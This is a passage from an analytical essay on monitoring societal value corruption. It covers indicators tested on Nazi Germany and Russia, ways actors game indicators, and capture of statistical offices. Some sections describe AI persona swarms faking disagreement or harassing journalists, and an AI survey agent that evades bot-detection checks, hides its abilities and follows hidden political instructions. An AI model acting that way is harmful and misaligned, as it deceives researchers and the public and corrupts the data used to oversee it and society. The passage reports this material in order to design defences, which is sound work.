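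There are still serious objections to acting early. At 14%, about six in seven warnings are false, and people who have heard several false warnings may ignore a true one. Alarms can also obstruct moral progress. A monitor in the 1990s would have flagged the growing acceptance of gay Americans, and if officials had responded by slowing that change, they would themselves have been interfering with people's values. Finally, measures meant to be temporary often remain after they are no longer needed, because the people who administer them come to depend on them.

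Ecologists mostly favour acting early. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) advises against waiting for visible harm, since by then it is often too late to prevent a collapse. This advice does not transfer directly to values, because people disagree about which changes in values are harmful, whereas hardly anyone wants a fishery to collapse. Objections to acting early are strongest for measures that restrict what people may say or hear, which could silence the critics a society needs if the alarm is false. They are much weaker for measures that reveal who paid for a message or give rival views a hearing, because people who were changing their minds for good reasons can still do so.

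Even these milder measures can influence opinion. An official warning that a view may result from manipulation could make its honest supporters ashamed to express it, and they may stay silent even after the monitor withdraws the warning. A monitor can limit the damage by publishing its data and error rates with the warning, setting an end date for each measure, and stating in advance what evidence would lead it to end a measure sooner.

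## Testing the indicators on Nazi Germany and on Russia since 2000

In Nazi Germany and in Russia under Vladimir Putin, the government took control of what most people heard and punished many of those who objected. Applying the indicators to both cases gives an idea of how much warning they could have provided. For the test to be fair, it must use only what an observer could have known at the time.

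### Germany up to July 1933

President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler's government inherited a radio system that was already under state control. A decree of 4 February let it ban newspapers and meetings. On 28 February, the day after the parliament building burned, another decree suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and police began arresting thousands of communists. On 23 March, parliament gave the cabinet power to make laws without its consent. The government banned the Social Democrats on 22 June and outlawed every party except the Nazi Party on 14 July. A law of 4 October then let the state decide who could work as a journalist.

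Germany had no opinion polls, so an observer would have had to measure belief diversity from votes. The effective number of parties, calculated from entropy with the smallest parties counted as one, was about 9.0 in September 1930 and 5.7 in July 1932. It recovered to 6.1 in November 1932 because the Nazi share of the vote fell from 37.3% to 33.1%. The indicator was improving less than three months before Hitler took office. It dropped to 5.2 in March 1933 and to 1 that November, when the ballot offered a single list.

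Votes also give the earliest sign of an unexplained shift. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930. But the Depression began between the two elections, and nobody could have said how much of the rise it explained. Many people may also have voted for the Nazis without their values having changed.

An index of source concentration would have missed the most important change, the Nazi takeover of radio, because radio was a state monopoly before and after January 1933. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues compared areas with and without access to radio in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015). While Weimar governments broadcast news favourable to themselves, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler's appointment the stations campaigned for him, and access to radio increased the Nazi vote in the March 1933 election. An observer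 could not have done this analysis in time, but could easily have noticed that the Nazis now controlled the stations.

The number of people punished for dissent rose steeply at first but later became a misleading indicator. At the end of July 1933, police held about 27,000 people without trial. Two years later, the concentration camps held fewer than 4,000. By then the ordinary courts were also jailing opponents, and few people still resisted openly.

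The table takes 14 July 1933 as the date when correction from within became very hard, because opponents could no longer organise legally.

| Indicator | What an observer could have seen | Date | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained shift | Nazi vote rises from 2.6% to 18.3% | September 1930 | 34 months |
| Belief diversity | Effective number of parties falls from 9.0 to 5.7 | July 1932 | 11 months |
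| Source concentration | New government controls radio, though the index stays the same | January 1933 | 5½ months |
| Punished dissent | Emergency decree and mass arrests | February 1933 | 4½ months |

Setting the deadline at 23 March instead would shorten each figure by almost four months, leaving less than one month after the mass arrests. The two clear signs came too late for any response slower than a general strike, while the two earlier ones were ambiguous. An annual survey might not have been taken at all between the arrests and the ban on other parties.

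### What Nazi schooling left behind

These dates show how the regime took control of institutions. The best evidence that it also changed people's values comes from surveys in 1996 and 2006. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses the answers of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. It counts people as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale for each of three questions. One question was whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

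About 4% of respondents met this definition. Among people born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, about 10% did. That was more than double the share among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s, so old age cannot explain it. Men born in the 1920s had also grown up under the regime but were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites, though women born in that decade were. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the most fanatical men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died.

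Radio does not seem to explain why the generation raised under the Nazis was more antisemitic than others. The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members per head did not predict the size of this difference. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations caused most of it. They infer this by elimination, because every German school taught the ideology, which left no unaffected region for comparison. Their conclusion is compatible with the findings on radio and votes, since broadcasts could sway adults in one election without having the lifelong effect that schooling had on children.

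The regime also built on older prejudice. In the third of districts where antisemitic parties had done best between 1890 and 1912, nearly 8% of modern respondents were committed antisemites, compared with just over 2% in the third where those parties had done worst. The generation born in the 1930s stood out most for its antisemitism in the places with the strongest antisemitic tradition, so wartime hardship alone is less likely to explain its hostility.

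Monitors relying on surveys would have missed the most affected generation, people born in the 1930s, until the war was under way. The oldest of them were nine in 1939, too young even for a survey that included teenagers.

### How far defeat and occupation undid the change

Foreign armies ended the regime in May 1945, and that autumn the American military government (OMGUS) began surveying Germans in its zone. In eleven surveys up to December 1946, an average of 47% called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out and 41% called it a bad idea, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–47)*. The average calling it a good idea badly carried out was 52% in 1947, two points higher than in 1945, according to the archive's *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)*. Young people were the most favourable. In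 August 1947, 68% of those under 30 called it a good idea badly carried out, according to *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*.

These figures do not measure support for genocide, because someone who remembered full employment could call National Socialism a good idea and still be horrified by the murder of the Jews. Fear probably did not inflate them, because the occupiers were removing Nazis from their jobs, which gave respondents reason to sound repentant.

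Another question asked people to choose between National Socialism and communism. The share choosing National Socialism rose from around 15% in 1946 to 40% in February 1949, according to *OMGUS Survey on the Choice between National Socialism and Communism (1946–49)*. Some of this rise may be due to what Germans were hearing about the Soviet zone, since few wanted communism in 1946 and even fewer did by 1949.

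Defeat therefore removed the regime's power at once but did little to change opinion in the first four years. Opinion changed more over the following decades. In the later surveys, the share of committed antisemites among Germans born after 1950 was only about a third of that among those born in the 1930s. Those surveys did not follow individuals, so they cannot show how many older people changed their minds, but some of the damage was still measurable sixty years after schools had stopped teaching antisemitism.

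### Russian television and the polling organisation that remained

When Putin became president in May 2000, three television channels reached most of Russia. The state ran RTR. The businessman Boris Berezovsky owned 49% of ORT and had largely set its political line. Vladimir Gusinsky owned NTV, which criticised the war in Chechnya. Police raided Gusinsky's company four days after the inauguration, and in April 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, citing unpaid debts. Berezovsky gave up his share of ORT at around the same time. Some of NTV's journalists moved to a smaller channel, TV-6, which went off the air in January 2002. They then moved to TVS, which the authorities closed in June 2003.

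If the three large channels had equal audiences, a concentration index calculated from each channel's share would have stayed at about 3,300, but it would have risen to 10,000 if channels under the same control were combined.

The state also moved against pollsters. In 2003 it replaced the board of VTsIOM, the leading polling institute, and the sociologist Yuri Levada left with his staff to found what became the Levada Center. In September 2016, less than two weeks before a parliamentary election, the justice ministry labelled the Levada Center a "foreign agent". The label comes from a 2012 law on organisations that receive foreign money and take part in what the state calls political activity.

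The Levada Center can still publish, and its polls remain useful to the government's supporters. PolitNavigator's *Западные слухи о росте недовольства в России явно преувеличены* calls it a foreign agent while citing its findings as evidence that the West exaggerates Russian discontent. But the foreign agent label may affect what people tell the center's interviewers. In its *Массовые представления об иностранных агентах* (2025), 37% of Russians said they would think worse of an organisation or politician that received the label.

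The same survey found that 51% now saw the law as a way to limit harmful Western influence and 27% saw it as a way to put pressure on independent organisations. In 2021 the second view was more common. Awareness of the law rose by 30 percentage points in those four years, and many people may therefore have formed their first opinion of it rather than changed an earlier one.

### Attitudes that jump and jump back

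Polls of Russians' views of foreign countries show much more sudden changes. The share with a good opinion of China rose from 55% in November 2013 to 77% in May 2014, according to Levada Center's *Отношение к Китаю, США, ЕС и Украине в январе 2026 года* (2026). Russia annexed Crimea between the two polls, in March 2014. Generational replacement can't move opinion by 22 points in six months, so a monitor would have investigated the change.

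The cause could have been television, Western sanctions or both. Attitudes to the United States suggest that such shifts are often shallow. Hostility reached 81% in January 2015 and 75% in May 2022, but in August 2025, while the US government was trying to settle the war in Ukraine, favourable opinions briefly outnumbered unfavourable ones. Values that schools had instilled over years would probably not reverse so fast.

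Opinion on the war is also less uniform than the headline figure implies. Obozrevatel's *Майже половина росіян вважає, що найгірше на тлі війни в Україні* reports that in a November 2026 Levada poll, 71% of Russians said they supported the army's actions, yet a record 68% wanted peace talks. List experiments on Putin's support found no clear sign that fear accounts for most of it. Overall, the evidence that Russians' values have changed is weaker than the evidence that their government controls what they hear.

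### Counting people prosecuted for speech

In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread what the state considers false information about the army. But recent counts of speech prosecutions are falling. The Russian rights group OVD-Info recorded 264 new cases in 2025 up to early December, compared with 340 in 2024 (*Repression in Russia in 2025*, 2026). Memorial, another rights group, which counts more kinds of charges, found 380 new speech defendants in the first nine months of 2026, down from 487 in the same months of 2025, according to The Insider's *FSB-linked charges appear in 67% of Russia’s political cases in 2026*.

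These numbers alone would give the false impression that Russia was becoming more tolerant. Memorial's total for all political defendants inside Russia rose by 4%, to 1,393. Cases about belonging to or supporting banned groups rose from 219 to 328, and many of these defendants had donated to Alexei Navalny's foundation. Anna Karetnikova, a human rights activist quoted in VOA's *Human Rights Group*, says the authorities are increasingly pursuing people who do not protest openly. The average sentence in political cases also rose, from six years in 2021 to eight in 2025, according to OVD-Info.

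Official statistics, however, show an increase in some speech charges. Cases of "public incitement to extremist activity" rose from 180 to 236 in early 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Political prosecutions in Russia rose by a third in early 2026* (2026). Memorial also found more charges of this kind, but fewer speech defendants overall.

Cases are becoming harder to count. Memorial's *Barometer of Repression* (2026) relies partly on court records and assigns each case to the quarter in which Memorial learned of it. *Страна на "терористи"*, a Bulgarian news report, cites Russian lawyers who found that courts had concealed the names of 1,312 of the 2,013 people convicted on terrorism charges from January to September 2026. At one military court, the number of hidden entries rose from 129 to 1,080 within a few days in March. In April a court banned Memorial as extremist after a closed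 trial, according to HRWF's *Human Rights in the World Newsletter* (2026).

The trend is clearer over a longer period. Memorial recognised 195 political prisoners in 2018, according to The Moscow Times' *Number of Political Prisoners in Russia Jumps to 195*, and 1,825 by the end of September 2026. Better detection could explain some of the increase, but concealment would have lowered the count.

### Two decades of warning

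Russian votes can serve as a rough measure of belief diversity, as German votes did. The effective number of parties fell from at least 6 in the parliamentary elections of 1999 and 2003 to about 3.5 in December 2007. Some of the fall reflects rules that kept rivals off the ballot, so it overstates how far opinions had converged.

The table takes March 2022 as the date when correction from within became very hard.

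| Indicator | What an observer could have seen | Date | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source concentration | State-controlled company takes over NTV | April 2001 | 21 years |
| Belief diversity | Effective number of parties falls to about 3.5 | December 2007 | 14 years |
| Punished dissent | "Foreign agent" law, after arrests at protests | July 2012 | 10 years |
| Unexplained shift | Approval of China rises by 22 points | May 2014 | 8 years |

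The deadline is a matter of judgement. If the chance had gone by mid-2012, when police had broken up the large protests against Putin's return to the presidency, there were eleven years left to act after the NTV takeover and none after the last two signs.

The indicators changed in a different order in each country. In Germany, the vote shifted before the state silenced anyone, because the Nazis won mass support while still in opposition. In Russia, state control of television came first. A monitor that waited for the indicators to change in a fixed order would have missed one of the two cases.

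### What hindsight adds

Each row looks more obvious now than it did at the time. Gazprom was NTV's creditor, so in 2001 an observer could reasonably have seen the dispute as commercial. NTV was also hardly a neutral source, since Gusinsky and other owners had used their channels to help re-elect Boris Yeltsin in 1996. In Germany, the fall in the Nazi vote in November 1932 could have persuaded a careful analyst that the danger was passing.

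The deadlines are also known only in hindsight. Nobody knew in February 1933 that five months remained, or in 2001 that there might be twenty years. Anyone who fills in such a table now also knows which election or decree to look for. Someone monitoring at the time would have had to set thresholds in advance and apply them to hundreds of other events that turned out not to matter.

### Why these cases cannot give a false-alarm rate

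Only countries without value corruption can supply a false-alarm rate, and Germany and Russia are in this test because things went badly there.

The indicators might have raised false alarms in countries this test leaves out, such as Italy. When Silvio Berlusconi became prime minister in 2001, he already owned the three largest private television channels, and his government gained influence over the public broadcaster. An alarm for media concentration that was sensitive enough to detect the NTV takeover in Russia would probably have gone off in Italy the same year, yet Italian voters removed Berlusconi in 2006. The American shift on same-sex marriage would also have set off an alarm for unexplained change, though opponents could still speak and organise freely.

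Two successes are too few to establish how often the indicators catch real cases. Indicators that caught only 22% of real cases would still catch two out of two about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). A better test would copy the one Goldstone and colleagues ran on political instability, which covered stable countries worldwide and used only the data available at the time. The assessors who decide which countries' values became corrupt should not know which countries the indicators had flagged, because that could influence their judgment.

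## How the actors being watched can fake healthy indicators

If a monitor started publishing an index of value corruption, some governments, parties and companies would try to improve their scores without improving anything else. This is called gaming, and it can make a good indicator misleading. Neither Hitler's government nor Putin's was gaming an index like this, because none existed.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

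In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, ordinary error accounts for part of the highest scores. If half of the variation between countries' belief-diversity scores is error, a country that scores 10 points above average is typically only about 5 points above average in true diversity. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still indicates more diversity on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if huge errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers can indicate less diversity.

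In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails at the extremes. Among democracies, fewer punishments for dissent may well indicate more tolerance, but the lowest counts can also come from societies where people are too afraid to dissent.

The causal variant occurs when the people who rely on a measure change it directly. Suppose a well-meaning media regulator notices that healthy societies have many newspapers and pays for fifty new ones. The number of newspapers was a good sign because independent people founded them, but the new ones depend on the regulator's money.

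The adversarial variant requires someone whose aims differ from the monitor's. A party that knows a monitor counts newspaper closures can buy a critical newspaper instead of closing it. Rewards make this worse. If a development bank lends cheaply to countries with few speech prosecutions, even governments that never cared about the count have a reason to lower it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

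### Hidden owners, licensed opponents and quiet penalties

An owner can conceal his control of the press by holding each outlet through a different relative or shell company. An index based on registered owners then shows more competition as he buys more of the market. Comparing the outlets' coverage may not expose him either, because he can let them disagree about everything except the few stories he needs to suppress. An AI company could similarly sell one model under several names, each with its own personality.

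A government can fake healthy dissent by licensing an opposition. It allows a few parties and newspapers to attack ministers, expose corruption and contest elections, as long as they avoid certain subjects. A monitor that only counts parties or critical articles will miss these limits. To find them, it has to look at what happened to people who raised the forbidden subjects.

People punished for dissent may not appear in any record of punishment. A university can decline to renew a lecturer's contract, and a tax office can inspect a restaurant whose owner signed a petition. Each decision could have an innocent explanation, so a monitor has to look for patterns across many cases. If inspectors visit 4% of restaurants in a city but 30% of those whose owners have criticised the mayor, the difference is probably not due to chance. But this comparison only works if there are enough critics, and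 the most frightened societies have too few.

### How an index can rise while debate disappears

A government can raise belief diversity by encouraging disagreement on harmless subjects. Suppose a monitor asks ten survey questions, calculates the effective number of positions on each, and publishes the average. Two concern the ruling party and the rights of a minority, and the other eight concern subjects such as diet, school uniforms and modern architecture. Over ten years, the state broadcaster stages lively arguments about the eight harmless ones and presents only one view on the other two.

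| | Effective positions before | Effective positions after |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two political questions | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Each of the eight harmless questions | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Published index | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The first index is (2 × 3.0 + 8 × 2.0) / 10 = 2.2, and the second is (2 × 1.2 + 8 × 3.0) / 10 ≈ 2.6. The index rose by a fifth even though disagreement about the government and the minority almost vanished. Every respondent answered honestly, so a list experiment would find nothing wrong. The monitor could publish each question separately or give the political ones more weight, but it would have to decide in advance which subjects matter, and a government could move its propaganda to one the questionnaire leaves out.

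### Fabricated posts in China

The best evidence on how a government fills public discussion with its own material comes from leaked emails. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analysed emails from 2013 and 2014 from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district with about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 posts that officials had written while posing as ordinary citizens. More than 200 government agencies had contributed.

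About 80% of the leaked posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with the government's critics, which is what most journalists and scholars had assumed such writers do. The posts came in bursts, often around events that could bring crowds onto the streets. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the district office reported that same evening that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

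A monitor that tracked the balance of praise and criticism on an issue would have missed this activity, because the posts avoided controversial issues. Members of the public were no better at spotting it. The researchers examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of writing for the government, and 65% were arguments or taunts aimed at foreign countries, which the real writers almost never produced.

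King and colleagues estimate that officials across China fabricated 448 million posts in 2013, including about one in every 178 on commercial social media sites. They scaled this total up from one district by the number of internet users, so it is much less certain than their finding that fabricated posts elsewhere in the country had similar content to the district's. They also could not measure how well the posts distracted people.

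### Coordinated AI personas

As far as King and colleagues could tell, people wrote all of the leaked posts, so the government needed a large staff. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could remove that need. One operator could run thousands of convincing personas and use millions of small tests to find the most persuasive messages, according to UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026). Each persona would keep its own identity and memory, write in its own style and adapt to replies, with very little human supervision.

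The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* is mainly about fake agreement, which can change people's opinions by making a view look popular. It lists detecting statistically unlikely consensus as one safeguard. But an operator who wanted a healthy score for belief diversity could tell the AI personas to disagree with one another, and a detector for excessive agreement would then find nothing.

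Swarms could also punish people. ScienceBlog describes how thousands of personas could send a journalist tailored abuse until she gave up public life. A count of punished dissent would not include her, because no court would have convicted her and no official threatened her.

### Drifting too slowly to set off the alarm

People who want to change a society's values can keep the shift from looking unexplained by choosing methods whose effects analysts will attribute to something else. They can work through schools, so that the change looks like cohort replacement, or run a campaign during a recession, so that the recession appears to be the cause.

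The actors being watched can also delay detection by moving slowly. A cumulative-sum alarm with a threshold of 3 takes about 6 years to catch a campaign that adds 1 unit of unexplained hostility towards a minority every year, by which time hostility has risen by 6 units. If the campaigners know that the alarm subtracts an allowance of 0.5 from each reading and add only 0.4 units a year, it takes about 23 years, and hostility rises by about 9 units. A lower allowance would catch the slower campaign sooner but cause more false alarms. The main protection is that few politicians can wait 23 years for results.

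### AI respondents in opinion surveys

Several of these indicators rely on surveys, which AI systems can now answer. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an AI agent that takes on a randomly generated age, income, education and political affiliation, remembers its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch inattentive people. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It usually declined tasks, such as reciting the US Constitution, that would have revealed unusual abilities.

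The agent also followed political instructions. It named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time, but only 11.7% of the time after Westwood added one sentence instructing it never to answer negatively about China. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate was leading in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

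Those polls were very close, so tiny changes mattered. Hiding a change in values takes more. Suppose that support for a minority's rights falls from 50% to 45%, and a government wants a survey of 1,500 people to show no change. If it adds *k* fake supporters, it needs

(0.45 × 1,500 + *k*) / (1,500 + *k*) = 0.5,

which gives *k* = 150, or about one in eleven of all the respondents.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than remaining in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's behaviour and devices over time. One of them works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise the company. But independent evidence partly supports their objection. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, identified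 five tests that AI agents often failed and people rarely did. Only 2.4% of people who took the survey in person failed any of them. On seven online platforms, the share who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, though some of these may have been people who copied and pasted their answers.

Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could get past the tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. They never caught the one whose designer had full access to the survey, although that designer did not try to beat one of the five tests, reCAPTCHA. This agent cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned only $1, so Zhang and colleagues think people are unlikely to be using such agents to make money. A government, which has other motives, could run the 150 fake supporters for less than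 $1,000 at that price, although it would first have to get them into the panel.

### How China stayed in 78th place

Changing the published figures is simpler than faking the data behind them. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rank. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened when a draft showed China falling from 78th to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with member countries, including China, for more capital.

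Aides to the Bank's president had staff test adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have helped China's rivals. Finally, a small group searched for figures they could plausibly question and changed three. China's score rose by less than a point, which was enough to return it to 78th. Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role (Fox Business, *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*). Machen and colleagues do not suggest that Chinese officials did anything improper.

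The case is partly about control over the measuring body, but it also shows how hard careful gaming is to detect. Experts really did disagree about one of the three figures, which concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, so a reviewer who checked only that figure might have accepted it. The three changes together were more suspicious because they all helped the same country and came after senior managers had seen the draft ranking.

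Governments could also improve their ranking openly. The Bank sold them advice, some of it on the conditions that the report scored, and after the 2018 edition it worked with Chinese officials on projects to improve China's results. A country that follows such advice may become a better place to do business, or it may reform only the rules that affect its score. The World Bank paused the report in 2020, after staff reported irregularities, and later discontinued it.

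### What each defence costs

Monitors can favor measures that are hard to fake. One is a face-to-face survey of randomly chosen addresses, because AI agents can't pose as residents in person. Another is whether ruling parties lose elections and leave office. But interviewers are expensive, and elections are too rare to give much warning. A determined government can also still frighten survey respondents, or let opposition parties it has approved win a few unimportant offices.

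By rotating its measures or leaving them unannounced, a monitor can exploit the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in agents whose designers had not seen the tests. It could, for example, draw half of its survey questions at random from a large secret pool. New questions have no earlier answers to compare with, but keeping the other half fixed preserves the record. This also adds a check, since a country that looks much healthier on the fixed questions than on the secret ones may be gaming the fixed ones. The actors being watched could still get round this defence by bribing someone who has seen the pool.

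Random audits work well against widespread cheating. If 10% of a country's outlets have a hidden owner, and a monitor investigates the finances of 20 outlets chosen at random, it has a chance of about

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of including at least one of them. If the owner controls just one large outlet out of 200, the chance is only 10%, so the monitor should audit outlets with big audiences more often. Auditors need legal powers to open company accounts, which a hostile government could use to harass its critics. An owner can also defeat the audit with a loyal friend who holds the shares legally and needs no written instructions.

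Cross-checks compare sources with different owners, such as official court statistics and the records of a human rights group, so an actor has to corrupt both in the same way to avoid detection. Someone has to pay for two sets of data and explain innocent differences between them, such as the one between Gallup and YouGov on same-sex marriage. A government can also shut down the source it does not control, as Russia did when a court banned Memorial. Sources with separate owners can still share a weakness. For example, two polling companies that recruit online could both admit the same AI respondents.

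### Secrecy and public trust

Most of these defences work better if the people being watched don't know the details, but secrecy makes the results harder to believe. Westwood withheld the code for his AI agent, and Rothschild and colleagues complain that others therefore cannot verify his central claims. A monitor that used secret questions to accuse a government of corrupting its citizens' values would face the same complaint from people with far more reason to distrust it.

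The monitor can reduce the conflict between preventing gaming and allowing public scrutiny by keeping each measure secret only until it has been used. Machen and colleagues recommended something similar for *Doing Business*. They proposed keeping the rankings confidential until the report was final, then opening the underlying data to outside researchers. A monitor could also give its questions and alarm thresholds to several independent institutions before a survey. If they released these with the results, anyone could check that the monitor had not chosen them to fit the answers. But the actors learn more about how the monitor works from each release, so it needs a steady supply of new measures. The public also still has to trust the monitor to be honest until the release.

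## Keeping the monitoring body from being captured or misused

An actor who captures the monitoring body controls the people who collect, publish or interpret its data, so the published result can be false even when every survey answer is genuine. This differs from gaming an indicator, which means feeding misleading data to an honest monitor. Capture also takes less effort to maintain, because a government has to plant fake respondents in every survey but may need to appoint a loyal director only once.

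The nearest precedents come from official statistics, because statistical offices also publish numbers that governments dislike.

### Four statistical offices

The Soviet census of 6 January 1937 counted about 162 million people, 6 million fewer than Stalin had announced three years earlier. Stalin's figure did not reflect the millions of deaths from the famine of 1932 and 1933. The census also asked about religion, and after two decades of official atheism more than half of people aged 16 and over said they were believers. In September the government declared the census invalid, and the secret police arrested and shot leading statisticians. A new census in 1939 reported about 170 million people and left out the question about religion. Historians could not study the 1937 results until around 1990.

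In early 2007 Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation of about 20% a year between late 2007 and early 2011, while the official figure was about 8%. In 2011 the government fined private consultants who published higher estimates, so opposition members of congress, who had legal immunity, published an average of those estimates instead. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina in 2013 and lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index.

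Andreas Georgiou took over Greece's statistical office in August 2010. That November he sent the EU a corrected 2009 deficit of 15.4% of national income, up from 13.6%, without a vote by the office's board. Prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit and, separately, of breaching his duty by skipping the vote. Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, points out that the European code for statisticians gives the head of the office sole responsibility for such figures. Courts repeatedly acquitted him on the first charge. On the second, one court acquitted him in 2016, but another convicted him in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that his trial had been unfair. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reports that Greece's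 supreme court has annulled the conviction.

On 1 August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier the bureau had reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. Trump said she had faked the numbers but offered no evidence. He withdrew his first choice of successor after some Republicans objected, and the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, on 7 August 2026. Mutikani (2026), reporting for Reuters, found no evidence that anyone has manipulated the figures since. On the day of the vote, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing.

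The firing may still have done harm. In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) compared how often newspapers mentioned uncertainty about economic policy in the weeks before and after the firing. They estimate that the increase in mentions implies about $20 billion in lost output, compared with the bureau's annual budget of $704 million. The estimate is rough because the weak jobs report and news of higher tariffs arrived at the same time. Erica Groshen, one of the four economists, used to run the bureau.

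### Appointments, budgets, prosecutions and access to data

Replacing the head of an agency may not be enough to control its figures. The commissioner has no role in producing the American job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). A loyal commissioner who wanted to change them would need help from career staff. Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist, says in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that whistleblowers would expose such meddling. But people are more willing to blow the whistle when they are hard to fire, and the administration plans to weaken job protections for about 50,000 federal employees. Groshen fears they will include people who produce statistics.

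Shierholz thinks lost trust and a lack of resources could do more lasting damage than direct meddling. The bureau's staff fell from 2,321 in 2024 to 1,846 in mid-2026, according to *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), and the agency for education statistics went from about 100 people to 12. Budget cuts are hard to classify as capture, since governments also cut spending for ordinary reasons. Eight of the 13 main statistical agencies have lost at least 18% of their purchasing power since 2009, under presidents of both parties. A monitor of values would be easier to underfund than an office that measures inflation, because investors complain when price data disappear, while few people would notice a missing survey about tolerance.

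Prosecution can intimidate statisticians even if it ends in acquittal. Georgiou's colleagues watched him spend about 15 years defending a number that European institutions had accepted. A court found him liable for "simple slander", which in Greece can include true statements that damage someone's reputation. Amstat News (2023) reports that the supreme court overturned a ruling against him in 2023. A government can also use the law against a whole organisation, as Russia did when it labelled the Levada Center a foreign agent.

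A monitor could keep its staff, money and legal freedom and still have little to analyse. AI companies can refuse to share conversation records, and a government can stop collecting data that outsiders rely on. In May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, announced that the Census Bureau had ended five "wasteful surveys", according to Federal News Network's *‘Bedrock’ federal data sets are disappearing, as statistical agencies face upheaval* (2025). Pierson and colleagues found no public figures even for the number of employees at two of the 13 statistical agencies.

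### Honest staff who change with their society

A monitor of values can also go wrong without any outside pressure, because its staff attend the same schools and consult the same AI assistants as everyone else. Suppose that 8% of them leave each year, and that their replacements come from schools that now teach contempt for a minority. After 15 years, the share of staff who grew up with that teaching is

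1 − 0.92¹⁵ ≈ 71%.

Staff who share the society's corrupted values might do every calculation correctly, but their values would affect the decisions that no formula settles, such as whether a ban on a minority's meetings counts as punishing dissent. They might also drop questions that seem pointless to them. Survey designers today would hardly spend money on asking whether to bring back slavery, and in 15 years the staff might feel the same about asking whether the minority should have the vote. Whistleblowers offer no protection, since nobody on the staff believes anything is wrong.

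Having staff re-rate old cases can show that their standard has changed. The monitor could also give the same cases to people whose standards have probably changed less or differently, such as foreign researchers, retired staff, emigrants and members of the minority. These groups have their own biases (emigrants, for example, may have left because they disliked the government), so a change in how much the groups disagree is more informative than the disagreement itself. If domestic and foreign raters agreed about a set of cases in 2030 and disagree about the same cases in 2040, at least one group's standard has changed, though someone still has to judge which group was right.

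### What the safeguards protect against

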